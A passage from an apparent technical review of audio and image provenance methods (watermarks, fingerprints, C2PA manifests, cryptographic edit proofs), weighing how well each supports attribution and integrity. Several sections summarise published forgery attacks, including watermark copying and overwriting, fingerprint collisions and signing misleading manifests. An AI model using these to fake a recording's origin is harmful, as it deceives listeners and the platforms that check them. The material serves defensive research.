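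If someone successfully removes a watermark, the app finds no watermark. If it treated a missing watermark as a sign of forgery, it would flag audio from every broadcaster that has never used watermarks as forged.

### Watermarks copied onto other speech

Looking up each identifier in the registry is an easy way to filter out accidental readings, which can be common. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the decoder of one image watermark reported a valid codeword for 2.7% of 18,000 queries about unmarked images. The lookup does not filter out copied identifiers, because those are in the registry.

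*KeyBound* measured how easily marks transfer by moving them from 300 short speech clips onto unrelated recordings and counting how many still verified.

| Watermark | Transferred marks that still verified |
|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 58.7% |
| Timbre | 22.7% |
| KeyBound | 4.3% |
| WavMark | 0% |

The test gave the forger the unmarked original of every clip, an advantage real forgers usually lack. AudioSeal's figure is also an upper limit, because on these clips the transfer copied part of the original speech along with the mark.

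*KeyBound* resists transfer because the shape of its mark depends on the recording that carries it. In a test without this dependence, every transferred mark passed verification. The protection lowers sound quality, with a PESQ score of 3.03 compared with 3.64 without it.

A secret key addresses a different forgery, in which someone writes a mark from scratch. The *KeyBound* verifier accepts a reading if at least 14 of its 16 bits match the issuer's registered payload. If a forger has no information about the key, the chance of passing is at most

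$$\frac{1 + 16 + 120}{2^{16}} \approx 0.2\%.$$

That may be tolerable when the listener already suspects a particular issuer, but a service that tried a thousand issuers' keys on one forged recording could expect about two to match. The guarantee also covers only a single recording, and the developers make no claim about a key that an issuer reuses many times. They acknowledge that someone might re-embed a genuine mark in new speech. To prevent this, they suggest authenticating the payload together with a fingerprint of the recording.

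Yang and colleagues hide a whole digital signature in the sound. By default, the signature covers only a short message, and when they moved signed marks to other clips, it remained valid on 188 of 200. In an optional mode, the signature also covers a description of the sound, and none of the transferred marks passed the content check. This check also rejected a mark moved to the most similar recording in a collection of 5,607 clips. In this mode, a verifier can distinguish three cases: a valid signature on matching audio, a valid signature on the wrong audio, and no valid signature.

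This mode slightly reduces sound quality and, like any tolerant comparison, may accept a recording with one word changed.

### Marks used to frame genuine speech

Copied marks can also mislead deepfake detectors, which weren't designed to read them. Some speech generators now watermark everything they produce, so a detector trained on their output may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the synthetic voice. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) shows that adding a watermark to genuine speech made such a detector more likely to classify it as fake, and removing the watermark from fake speech made the detector more likely to classify it as genuine.

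A detector trained on unmarked speech was not susceptible to either attack and generalised better. Training such a detector requires unmarked synthetic speech, which will become harder to collect as more generators add marks by default.

### Watermarks replaced with another

An attacker can replace one attribution with another in a single step. In *Yours or Mine?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) overwrote AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark watermarks with marks of their own. With access to the original embedding software, they destroyed the first message in at least 99.8% of cases and could read the new one every time. They counted a message as destroyed if even one bit was wrong, but the damage was usually much greater. About half of AudioSeal's bits were wrong afterwards, as many as would be expected from guessing.

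Many developers rely on keeping a model's weights secret. Yao and colleagues tested that defence by training their own versions of the three tools, in some cases on different data. These versions still destroyed the original message at least 98.4% of the time, apparently because tools with the same architecture learn to hide marks in similar places. Restricting access to the detector helps somewhat, because fewer than ten results from the real detector cut the training an attacker needed by more than half. However, the attack also worked without any detector results.

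Marks from different tools mostly left each other intact, so an issuer could add two unrelated watermarks and an opponent would have to overwrite both. Both the issuer's marks and the opponent's would reduce sound quality. Stacking three marks to cover all three tools lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from about 24 dB to 20 dB.

Overwriting can also defeat the cross-check that Collomosse and Parsons proposed, which compares a fingerprint in the signed manifest with the audio. Suppose a stranger overwrites the company's mark and registers the unchanged announcement under their own name. The new identifier leads to a validly signed manifest whose fingerprint matches the audio, so the app names the wrong issuer.

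The service can only catch this if the company registered its recording before the stranger did and the service searches its whole registry for duplicates, which risks more false matches.

### Forged fingerprint matches and leaked content

A forger can also alter a recording until its fingerprint matches that of someone else's recording. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this only on images. With changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, they made at least 97% of unrelated pictures match a chosen target under two learned fingerprints. Those two were among the best at recognising altered copies. Forgeries against older perceptual hashes succeeded no more than 6% of the time, even with changes twice as large.

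Robust learned image fingerprints may be easier to forge because their values change smoothly as the image changes. This smoothness helps them tolerate compression but also helps an attacker steer their values. The learned audio fingerprints NMFP and CLAP may have the same weakness, while Chromaprint is closer in design to the older hashes. Someone would have to test this on audio to know.

The benchmark also showed that fingerprints can compromise privacy. A manifest can contain a fingerprint that anyone may read, so the researchers trained a network to rebuild images from their fingerprints. The resulting thumbnails often had recognisable colours, layout and types of object. In searches among 5,000 images, up to 1.9% of the thumbnails retrieved their original, about 95 times the rate expected by chance.

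They did not try to rebuild speech from fingerprints. A fingerprint of a public announcement would reveal little anyway, but a leak could matter if a journalist registers an interview months before broadcasting it.

One defence is to compute the fingerprint with a secret key. An attacker without the key could no longer identify images better than chance. However, the keyed version detected 52% of altered copies, compared with 61% for the fingerprint it was based on. Also, only a key holder can compute it to check for a match. MerkleSpeech hashes fingerprints to avoid publishing them, but this removes all tolerance for small changes.

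Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that neither watermarks nor fingerprints are a "security boundary". Someone must therefore confirm the manifest that a match points to, and services should never present the match as evidence that the content is authentic.

### A valid manifest that contradicts the watermark

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a deception in which every mark is genuine. Someone takes a watermarked AI-generated image and signs it with standard software, producing a manifest that records an edit but doesn't mention AI. The signature is valid, the hash matches and the watermark is readable, but the manifest implies that a person made an image the watermark identifies as AI-generated.

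Software that checks only the watermark or only the manifest will miss a contradiction between them. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the possible combinations into four states and split the last by whether the manifest discloses AI use. They also wrote a joint check that reads both marks and assigns each image to a state.

| Valid manifest | AI watermark found | State | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
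| No | No | Silent zone | 500 |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance | 500 |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content | 0 |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | Dual signal: verified synthetic | 500 |
| Yes, but it does not mention AI | Yes | Dual signal: authenticated fake | 2,000 |

All the test files came from the same 500 AI-generated images. The watermark was Pixel Seal, which carries 256 bits, and the check counted it as present if at least 75% of the bits were right. Of the 2,000 contradictory files, 500 were unprocessed. The researchers compressed the other 1,500, cropped them or put them through a simulated screenshot before signing them. The joint check classified all 3,500 files correctly.

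The researchers also submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public website for checking manifests. With an honest manifest, the site showed the image as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it showed the image as human-edited and did not mention AI. In both cases it warned that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because they had created the certificate themselves. A signer with a trusted certificate would not trigger that warning.

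The perfect score mostly reflects how well Pixel Seal survived. Even the worst-affected image kept 90% of its watermark bits, and once software has read both marks correctly, it only has to follow the table. The experiment included no signed images without a watermark, so it did not directly measure how often the check would wrongly flag an honest photographer's image. For this watermark the risk should be tiny, since the probability of 256 random bits reaching 75% agreement is about $2 \times 10^{-16}$.

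"Authenticated fake" is a harsh name, because the check can also flag files made without any intent to deceive. A designer could open an AI-generated picture in an editor that can't read its watermark, adjust the colours and export it with a valid manifest. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that signing software should look for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest. This would prevent many innocent contradictions, but every signing tool would need access to detectors for many companies' watermarks. Sharing those detectors more widely would also make it easier for attackers to use them.

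The joint check also depends on the watermark still being there. If someone removes it before signing, the check classifies the file as "authenticated content" because no watermark contradicts the misleading manifest. Nemecek and colleagues consider this failure arguably more dangerous than a contradiction between the watermark and the manifest.

### Applying the joint check to audio

The table would work equally well for recordings, but its watermark readings would be less reliable. Common audio watermarks carry 16 bits, so random bits would reach a 75% threshold, or 12 correct bits, 3.8% of the time. A joint check for audio would therefore need a separate detector that reports whether any mark is present, as AudioSeal's does.

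That detector can fire when no one has forged a mark. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested it on 1,000 unmarked recordings of human speech, using a threshold fixed in advance. It flagged 4.3% of the untouched recordings. After eight passes through a codec, it flagged 7.0% with Opus, 42.2% with the neural codec Mimi and 79.1% with EnCodec. *KeyBound* reports a similar effect after one pass through EnCodec, with the detector flagging 58% of unmarked clips.

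Kazempourradi and colleagues found no false alarms from AudioSeal in their watermark tests, though they counted a detection only if the mark covered at least 80% of the recording. This threshold probably explains much of the difference.

Even a 4.3% false-positive rate would produce mostly wrong accusations when few recordings are synthetic. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 recordings whose signed manifests do not mention AI, and ten are synthetic. If the detector catches all ten, it will also flag about 43 human recordings, or roughly four out of every five it flags. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more marks that processing has weakened.

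Mixing human and synthetic audio adds a difficulty that the image tests did not cover. If a radio documentary made by people quotes ten seconds of a synthetic voice, a check that gives one verdict per file would report a contradiction, even if the manifest is accurate. AudioSeal can locate the watermarked stretch, so software could compare it with the manifest's entry for that stretch, if there is one.

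Agreement between the two marks does not establish attribution either. If someone makes the "Tuesday" version of the water company's announcement with a watermarked synthetic voice and honestly signs it as AI-generated, the file counts as "verified synthetic", just as the company's own announcement does. Listeners can tell the two apart only by who signed them, so an app that reports the state without the signer's name would omit the most useful information.

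### Stolen keys and revocation

A thief who obtains a company's private key can sign a false announcement, register its fingerprint and embed a fresh watermark. The announcement will then pass every cross-check as the company's own. The certificate authority usually responds by revoking the certificate, but this works only if the listener's software checks for revocation.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional. In one case it describes, Adam Horshack showed how to get a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the user that the certificate had been revoked.

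The revocation check is optional for privacy reasons. C2PA permits only an online query about a particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer downloadable lists of revoked certificates because they protect privacy much better, but C2PA forbids them.

Revoking a stolen key can also hurt the issuer, because software that rejects everything signed with the key will reject genuine announcements the company signed before the theft. A reliable signing date would distinguish those announcements from forgeries signed later, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone could replace a manifest's timestamp without detection.

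Revocation is the wrong response to a copied watermark, because the copied identifier leads to a manifest that the company did sign. The company could instead withdraw the identifier from the registry. This would remove the false attribution from the forgery, but it would also remove the correct attribution from every faithful copy of the announcement that depends on the watermark.

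## Other designs that try to allow harmless edits

MerkleSpeech's attribution tier accepts altered speech, and its integrity tier rejects a copy that a platform has only resampled. Several prototypes aim for a standard between these two, accepting compressed copies but rejecting copies with changed words. Some allow small differences between fingerprints, and others map where a watermark is missing or retrieve the original recording. The strictest designs require editors to prove which edits they made.

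### Speech that carries its own fingerprint

*SpeechVerifier* (2025) presents a check that needs no registry. The issuer's software computes a 256-bit fingerprint of the speech and hides it in the same recording as a watermark. A listener's software reads the hidden fingerprint $\hat{b}$, computes a fresh one $b'$ from the sound, and accepts the copy if

$$d(b', \hat{b}) \le 42,$$

where $d$ counts the bits that differ.

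The same design is also called SpeeCheck. The two papers have nearly identical abstracts and the same threshold, so they are almost certainly versions of one work and should not count as independent evidence.

The basic idea is older. In *Speech Manipulation Detection Method using Audio Watermarking*, Muroi and Kondo (2022) hid a fingerprint of the speech spectrum in the recording, along with encrypted frame numbers. *SpeechVerifier* adds a neural network that learns which changes to ignore. The network takes features from wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained on unlabelled recordings, and averages them over windows of several lengths. It then condenses the result into a vector of 256 numbers, whose signs become the fingerprint's bits.

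During training, the network sees each recording together with harmlessly processed copies and tampered ones. If $v$ is the vector of the original, $v_+$ that of a harmless copy, and $v_k$ those of all the recordings in the comparison, training minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(v \cdot v_+ / 0.05)}{\sum_k \exp(v \cdot v_k / 0.05)}.$$

This value is small only when the harmless copy is much more similar to the original than the tampered copies are. Suppose the similarity is 0.95 for a compressed copy and 0.80 for one with a changed word. Dividing by 0.05 turns the difference of 0.15 into 3, so the compressed copy's term is $e^3$, or about 20, times as large.

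When the developers replaced wav2vec with MFCCs, the features that MerkleSpeech uses, the equal error rate rose only from 0.13% to 0.21%. Removing the windows of several lengths raised it to 19.6%. These results suggest that training on examples of harmless and harmful edits matters more than the choice of features, although Ono hoped that a fingerprint from a speech model would tolerate harmless processing better.

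### How well the comparison works

The developers trained the network on 5,000 utterances from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews and public videos. They tested it on 500 other VoxCeleb utterances and 500 from LibriSpeech. The harmless processing was MP3 compression at 128 kb/s, re-saving as WAV, resampling, and noise suppression. The tampering included deleting, inserting, replacing, muting and reordering speech, as well as synthesizing speech and altering voices.

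| | VoxCeleb | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless copies accepted | 100% | 99% |
| Tampered copies accepted | 0% | 2% |
| Equal error rate for small insertions | 0% | 6% |

A perfect score on 500 utterances is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. The experiments used mostly clean English speech, and the scheme needs at least two seconds of audio. Its watermark is fairly unobtrusive, with a PESQ score of 4.28.

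The smallest deletions, insertions and replacements in the test affected about 10% of a recording. That would be about three seconds of the water company's thirty-second announcement, but the word "Friday" lasts only about half a second. *SpeechVerifier* gives the example of removing "not" from a twenty-second speech, which affects about 1% of the audio. The results therefore don't show whether the check would catch the short edits it is needed for.

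An edit can fail the check by changing the fingerprint or by damaging the watermark. In one of the developers' published examples, replacing "innocent" with "guilty" changed the fingerprint computed from the sound by only 15 bits, well within the threshold. The code read from the watermark changed far more, leaving it 123 bits from the fingerprint. In another example, a synthetic sentence with entirely different words had a fingerprint only 29 bits from that of the real recording. In both cases, only the damaged watermark exposed the tampering, though other edits did push the fingerprint past the threshold.

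This is a serious weakness because the scheme uses AudioSeal, a public tool, and has no secret key or signature. A forger could read the watermark, change "innocent" to "guilty", and write the same watermark back into the result. The forgery would probably pass because the fingerprint would change by only 15 bits. If an edit changed the fingerprint too much, the forger could compute the new fingerprint and embed that instead. A passing result therefore supports integrity only if the listener trusts that nobody has marked the recording again, and it does not support attribution at all.

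The scheme also rejects faithful excerpts. AudioSeal carries 16 bits, so the software divides the recording into sixteen equal parts and hides a piece of the fingerprint in each. In the thirty-second announcement, each part lasts about 1.9 seconds. If the radio station quotes eight seconds, the listener's software will divide the excerpt into half-second parts and read the wrong bits. Any edit that changes the recording's length also moves the boundaries, which is probably why changing a single word can damage most of the watermark.

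### Sending the fingerprint separately, or comparing words

On phone calls, the caller's equipment can send fingerprints through a separate channel. In *BVI* (2026), an organisation's equipment sends a short fingerprint for each frame of speech over a channel protected by a key. The receiving handset computes its own fingerprints and accepts each frame if its two fingerprints differ in few enough bits. The share of frames accepted over a sliding window measures the call's integrity. This supports both claims during the call, provided the handset has the right key for the organisation.

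When the call ends, the equipment builds a Merkle tree from the fingerprints and records its root on a blockchain so that third parties can check a saved recording later. But hashing removes the tolerance for small differences, so the later check would be as tolerant as the one during the call only if someone kept the original fingerprints.

Software could also compare transcripts, which would target the words directly. *SpeechVerifier* reports that speech recognition on processed copies had a word error rate of 1.2% after compression, 6.9% after resampling and 8.2% after noise suppression. Inspection showed that most of the errors did not affect the meaning, so an exact comparison would reject many faithful copies. Deleting about a tenth of the speech raised the error rate to 21.7%, but changing the speaker's voice raised it to only 8.6%, about the same as noise suppression. A transcript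 check would therefore need some tolerance for recognition errors and a separate test of the voice.

### Watermarks that locate altered stretches

*WaveVerify* (Pujari and Rattani, 2025) describes a watermark with a separate "locator" network that detects whether each audio sample carries the mark. This could show listeners which part of a file has changed, which a single verdict for the whole file can't do. If someone replaces "Friday" with an unmarked "Tuesday", the locator should find a half-second gap in the watermark. It should find no gap in a platform's resampled copy, so this method could separate two cases that MerkleSpeech's integrity tier does not distinguish.

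The generator turns the watermark message into scale values $\gamma$ and shift values $\beta$, then applies them to the network's internal description of the sound, $F$:

$$F' = \gamma \odot F + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ means that each element of $F$ is multiplied by its own scale value. Doing this at several layers spreads the mark across different frequencies and lengths of time. The researchers trained the locator much as AudioSeal's developers trained their detector, replacing a fifth of the marked audio in pieces of a tenth of a second.

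Pujari and Rattani measured accuracy as the overlap between the marked stretches that the locator reported and the real ones:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{length that both cover}}{\text{length that either covers}}.$$

They tested 1,000 ten-second clips per condition, from two datasets that they had not used for training.

| Processing | WaveVerify | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 0.895 | 0.870 |
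| Resampling to 8 kHz | 0.989 | 0.812 | 0.834 |
| Removing everything below 3,500 Hz | 0.984 | 0.612 | 0.595 |

In a fully marked ten-second clip, a score of 0.98 means about 0.2 seconds of error in total, enough to cover the word "not". The scores are averages, so they do not measure how often the locator misses a particular short word.

The locator also works well on partly marked recordings. When Pujari and Rattani removed the watermark from random parts of a recording, WaveVerify's overlap stayed at 0.98 or higher even with 90% of the watermark removed, while AudioSeal's fell to 0.65 with 70% removed.

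The locator can detect only unmarked audio that someone has added or substituted. If an editor deletes "not", all the remaining audio still carries the mark. Reordering adds no unmarked audio either, and the researchers trained the watermark to survive it. After they reversed, rotated or shuffled recordings, WaveVerify read every message bit correctly and the overlap stayed above 0.95. This is useful for attribution, but an announcement with its northern and southern districts swapped would appear fully marked.

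Pujari and Rattani have published the code and trained models, so a forger could also read the message in the genuine audio and add the same mark to the false word. The map of marked stretches is therefore evidence of integrity only if the editor hasn't done this. The watermark message can support attribution if the listener trusts that only the issuer uses it.

### Retrieving the original broadcast

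Simmons and Winograd (2024), in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media*, describe a design in which a platform that cannot validate a clip retrieves the broadcaster's own version of the same passage, which avoids having to decide how much difference is acceptable. Simmons and Winograd both work for Verance, a watermarking company. Their design uses two open standards, C2PA for the manifests and a television watermark from the US broadcast standards body ATSC.

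Suppose a viewer records a thirty-minute news programme and posts a twenty-second clip. The recording has lost any manifest, but its watermark contains a fixed code for the broadcaster's server and a counter that rises throughout the programme. The platform then proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the counter at the start and end of the clip and requests the manifest for that period.
2. It checks the manifest's signature and confirms that the signer is on a list of trusted broadcasters.
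3. It follows a link in the manifest to the broadcaster's stored copy.
4. It uses a Merkle tree to check the relevant twenty seconds without downloading the rest.

The platform can then post the original alongside the viewer's clip or in its place, let the viewer choose between them, compare them automatically, or send both to a moderator.

Simmons and Winograd assume that anyone can change or remove the watermark, so they treat it only as an untrusted pointer. If a forger copies the water company's watermark onto a clip saying "the tap water is perfectly safe", the platform will retrieve the genuine warning. Listeners who hear both versions will notice the contradiction. The stored copy has strong evidence for attribution and integrity, but the uploaded clip has only a pointer, so someone must still compare the two. Automatically replacing the clip with the stored copy would avoid the comparison,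 but it would also erase any comments a reporter had added over the announcement.

The design also brings the amount of data needed for chunk-by-chunk checking closer to what a watermark can carry. The ATSC audio watermark carries 50 bits every 1.5 seconds, enough for the server code and the counter. ATSC needs far fewer bits than MerkleSpeech, partly because it assigns short server codes centrally.

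Simmons and Winograd analyse scenarios but do not test the whole system. There is stronger evidence for the watermark itself, which US broadcasters already use for interactive television. In ATSC's tests, it survived AAC compression at 32 kb/s, and trained listeners could not reliably distinguish marked audio from the original. Software takes an average of 2.25 seconds to read the first pointer. It can then track its position in the programme to within two milliseconds, but it can locate the boundaries of edits only to within a second. Removing a 0.2-second word should shift the later audio by a hundred times the two-millisecond tracking error, so the software could in principle detect the cut even if it could not locate it exactly.

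Copies made over the telephone might be a problem because the mark lies between 2.5 and 5 kHz, and a line that carries nothing above 3.4 kHz removes nearly two thirds of that range.

Everything else depends on the broadcaster's servers and the list of trusted signers. One advantage of this dependence is that, if a key is stolen, the broadcaster can publish newly signed manifests without changing the watermarked copies people already have. For live programmes, the manifest covers a completed stretch of the broadcast, so the check always lags somewhat behind the broadcast.

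### Reading a watermark without its secret key

With MerkleSpeech and *KeyBound*, the public needs a key holder to read the watermark's payload. *Puppy* (İşler, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general remedy for watermarks that use the same secret to add and read the mark. Its protocol lets anyone check a watermark as often as they like through a third party that need not be trustworthy, while the owner stays offline.

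One version runs the check in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its data from the computer's operator, so the verifier has to trust the hardware. The other uses two-party computation, in which two computers work out a joint answer without showing each other their inputs. It relies on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in the hardware. İşler and colleagues have proved that both versions are secure and have converted four existing watermarks.

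*PVMark* (2025) solves a related problem for watermarked text. The party with the key runs the detector, then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly, without revealing the key. The public no longer has to trust that party's word, but detection still requires someone with the key.

These methods strengthen attribution by making the watermark reading more trustworthy. They don't help establish integrity, because they tolerate the same edits as the underlying watermark. If someone copied the mark onto other speech, a detector would still read it correctly, and the proof would confirm that reading.

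### Proving that only permitted edits were made

The standard way to record an edit is for the editing software to sign a new manifest. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this assumes the editing software is trustworthy. A cryptographic proof can remove that assumption. Let $x$ be the original recording, $\sigma$ its signature, $pk$ the matching public key, $t$ the declared edit and $y$ the published version. The editor proves that

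$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(x), \sigma) = \text{true} \quad\text{and}\quad y = t(x),$$

while keeping $x$ secret. A newspaper could cut a source's name from an interview and prove that the rest came unchanged from the signed recording. The usual tool is a zk-SNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly.

Daniel Kang tried this approach in the Attested Audio Experiment with zkpod.ai, an AI project connected with the podcast Zero Knowledge. He wanted to show that edited audio came from a real recording, not from zkpod.ai's synthetic speech. *ZKMicrophone* describes a similar prototype that keeps a signing key inside a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, attached to an external microphone. The project came out of a hackathon, according to *Eito Miyamura, ZK Microphone* (2024), a podcast interview with one of its creators. These prototypes show that the parts can work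 together, but not that the system would withstand attack or run efficiently.

Efficiency has been a major obstacle. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) proposes image signatures that survive cropping. It finds zk-SNARKs more flexible, because they can also cover scaling, compression and blurring, but criticises their large proofs and slow verification.

*Trust the Voice, Hide the Source* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof designed specifically for audio. It shows that a device from an authorised group made the recording, without revealing which device, and that the editor made only the declared edits. General-purpose proof systems first translate the computation into a circuit of simple arithmetic steps. This proof skips that translation and avoids repeating work over the whole recording.

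In one test, Fu and colleagues removed 16,384 samples from a recording of 524,288. At 16,000 samples per second, that would be about one second cut from a 33-second recording, which is about as long as the water company's announcement. Their method produced the proof 398 times as fast as a general-purpose zk-SNARK and verified it 160 times as fast. It also used less than a 1,600th of the memory, and the proof was 45% smaller.

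A one-second cut is long enough to remove the word "not". The proof would still be valid, because it shows that the editor made the declared cut, not that the cut was harmless. A verifier therefore has to decide which edits to permit, or show listeners where the cuts are. Which edits to permit depends on the purpose. ETHGlobal's *zkSampler*, a hackathon project for musicians, proves that a clip comes from a particular sample through permitted changes such as pitch shifts, time stretching and reversal. A broadcaster would probably not allow speech to be reversed.

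The proof also applies only to the exact audio $y$. If a platform re-encodes $y$, it has to prove that step too, or the link is broken. A cut is easy to express as arithmetic, but a lossy codec involves many rounding steps and would probably take much more computation to prove. The platform would also have to preserve the proof or provide a way to retrieve it.

For verified copies, this gives much stronger evidence of integrity than a fingerprint threshold, and it also attributes the recording to a device or group of devices. Both the evidence and the attribution depend on the device keys staying secret. Yang and colleagues point out, about the signature they hide in the sound, that audio played through a loudspeaker and captured again is a new recording. Someone could also play a cloned voice to an authorised signing microphone and obtain a valid signature.

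### Attribution to a model and its training data

Attribution can also mean identifying the system that generated a piece of audio. In *DualMark*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained a music generator to embed one mark for the model and another for the source of its training data. They used 1,000 recordings in ten genres and treated each genre as a separate source. The model mark achieved an F1 score of 97%, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. For the data mark, the area under the curve was 91.5%, where 50% is guessing. Neither mark identifies who published a track or shows whether anyone changed it later.

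### The designs compared

The table covers the designs that check speech or audio files. In the last column, "registry" includes any online store or service that the check depends on.

| Design | Edits it tolerates | Edits it catches | Dependence on a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpeechVerifier* | MP3 compression, resampling and noise suppression | Changed, deleted or reordered speech, unless the forger renews the watermark; it also rejects faithful excerpts | None |
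| *BVI* | Conversion and data loss during a phone call | Frames whose fingerprints differ too much | None during the call, but a separate data channel; a blockchain and the saved fingerprints afterwards |
| WaveVerify, by Pujari and Rattani | Resampling, filtering and changes of speed | Unmarked audio that someone inserts or substitutes, but not deletions or reordering | None to locate the mark; a list of messages to name the issuer |
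| Broadcast design of Simmons and Winograd | Any edit that leaves the watermark readable | Differences that a person or program finds by comparing the clip with the original | High: the broadcaster's servers must supply the manifest and the original |
| Puppy, by İşler and colleagues | Whatever the underlying watermark survives | None | A third party must help with each check |
| Proofs by Fu and colleagues | Declared edits that the verifier permits | Any undeclared change, including harmless re-encoding | None if the proof travels with the file; the verifier must know the authorised device group |

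## What the C2PA standard, expert reviews and the law ask for

An issuer signing audio today is more likely to use C2PA manifests than any of these prototypes. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary from February 2026, reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates support the format. Microsoft co-founded C2PA in 2021, so it has a stake in the standard's success. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, sets out what conforming software must do, but outside reviewers have found that products do not always comply.

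### Building the manifest

Suppose the water company generates its announcement with a speech model, adds a watermark and then signs the result. Its software first gathers the assertions:

| Assertion | What it records for the announcement |
|---|---|
| Actions | A named speech generator created the recording on Monday morning, using a trained model |
| AI disclosure | The type and name of the model |
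| Soft binding | The watermark algorithm and the identifier hidden in the sound |
| Hard binding | A cryptographic hash of the marked audio |

The software then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with the company's private key. If someone changes an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they change that hash as well, the signature check fails.

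C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains that a standard manifest must contain exactly one hard binding. The manifest's list of actions must start with "created", for something new, or "opened", for work on an existing recording. The company has to add the watermark before computing the hard binding, because watermarking changes the audio's bytes.

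The audio formats that can carry a manifest include Ogg Vorbis, which C2PA added in version 2.3.

Later editors can remove an assertion but can't rewrite it. A broadcaster might remove one to hide which reporter's phone recorded an interview. Under C2PA's specification, the broadcaster's new claim must identify the missing assertion, so readers can see what kind of information was removed. Nobody may remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

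### Checking the manifest

A validator, meaning software that checks manifests, has to confirm four things:

1. The company's signature on the claim is valid.
2. The company's certificate leads back to an authority on the trust list.
3. Every assertion matches its hash in the claim.
4. A fresh hash of the received audio matches the hard binding.

Only the last check involves the sound. An assertion can also point to data stored elsewhere, such as a long transcript. Validators don't fetch that data during an ordinary check, so a valid result does not cover it.

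According to C2PA (2025), the official trust list came with version 2.0 of the standard in January 2024 and is now part of a conformance programme that certifies products and certificate authorities.

The holder of a trusted certificate can still sign false statements. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of a PC can modify any program on it, including the one that writes manifests, and then sign the result with a genuine key. Since version 2.3, a certificate can show how secure the signing environment was. A speech service in a guarded data centre could have a higher security level than a journalist's laptop, but in January 2026 C2PA had no guidance on how to show that difference to listeners.

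Streaming needs a different kind of hard binding, because a player can't wait for the end of a broadcast before checking the beginning. For fragmented files in the MP4 family, C2PA uses a Merkle tree, which lets the player check each fragment as it arrives. The manifest contains the hashes from one level of the tree, and each fragment carries its position and any further hashes needed to connect it to that level.

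MerkleSpeech uses its tree in much the same way, but its leaves come from fingerprints of the speech. C2PA's leaves are hashes of bytes, so re-encoding a fragment always breaks the match. Unlike MerkleSpeech's signature, C2PA's manifest also records the number of leaves, so a validator can tell if someone has removed the end of a recording.

### What a valid result leaves out

Golaszewski and colleagues tested the standard and several products that implement it. They found that C2PA makes only two security claims. One is that validators can detect tampering with the manifest. The other, which they call "weak file integrity", is that validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.

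The hash has to exclude an embedded manifest, since a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. Developers may exclude other parts too. Google's Pixel 10 Pro camera left a photo's location outside the hash so that people could remove it later for privacy. Researchers changed the location in one photo, and a certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. An audio recorder with the same design would protect an interview's sound but not the record of where it took place.

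The researchers want validators to detect a change to any bit of the file, which they call "strong file integrity". They also want all validators to agree on whether a manifest is valid and when the issuer signed it. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3, but the researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

Signed files can also stop validating as they age. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so signed election announcements could become unverifiable while officials must still keep them.

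Young and colleagues describe the conformance programme as a foundation for high-confidence validation. Golaszewski and colleagues object that it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and that nobody inspects the source code. Golaszewski and colleagues have the stronger evidence here, because they showed certified validators disagreeing about the same file. They worked with images, but audio manifests depend on the same certificates and signing rules.

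### Recovering a lost manifest

When a platform has stripped the manifest, a validator can use a soft binding to look for a copy. C2PA has defined a standard web interface for this:

1. The listener's software reads the watermark or computes a fingerprint.
2. It sends the result to a manifest repository, along with the name of the algorithm.
3. The repository returns the identifiers of any matching manifests, up to ten by default.
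4. The software downloads a manifest and checks it like an embedded one.

Software that can't run the algorithm itself may upload the whole recording to the repository, which runs it instead. This is harmless for a public warning, but it would give a private voice message to whoever operates the repository.

C2PA keeps a public list of soft-binding algorithms. In September 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues found 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints on it, and ISCC was the only fingerprint that was an open standard for several kinds of media. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard recommends but does not require that issuers choose from the list, so a company could still use an algorithm that most listeners' tools don't support.

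The software also has to know which repository to query. C2PA describes a directory service that connects each watermark to the places where its manifest is stored. Collomosse and Parsons suggest putting the directory on a distributed ledger, which organisations can maintain together without having to trust one another.

The interface helps if a forger replaces the company's manifest but leaves its watermark in place, because the software can fetch the original manifest and show that it disagrees with the forged one. It helps less if the forger replaces both. C2PA discusses that case using a journalist's audio recording, and says the listener will notice the wrong name on the signature. But the listener must already know whose name to expect, and someone who receives a forwarded voice message often won't.

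### What a validator can still say about altered audio

A soft binding must not serve as a hard binding, so a recovered manifest includes its own hard binding, a hash. The validator can report the received audio as unchanged only if the audio matches that hash.

| What the validator finds | What it can report about the audio |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file, and a matching hash | The company signed this audio, and the parts that the hash covers are unchanged |
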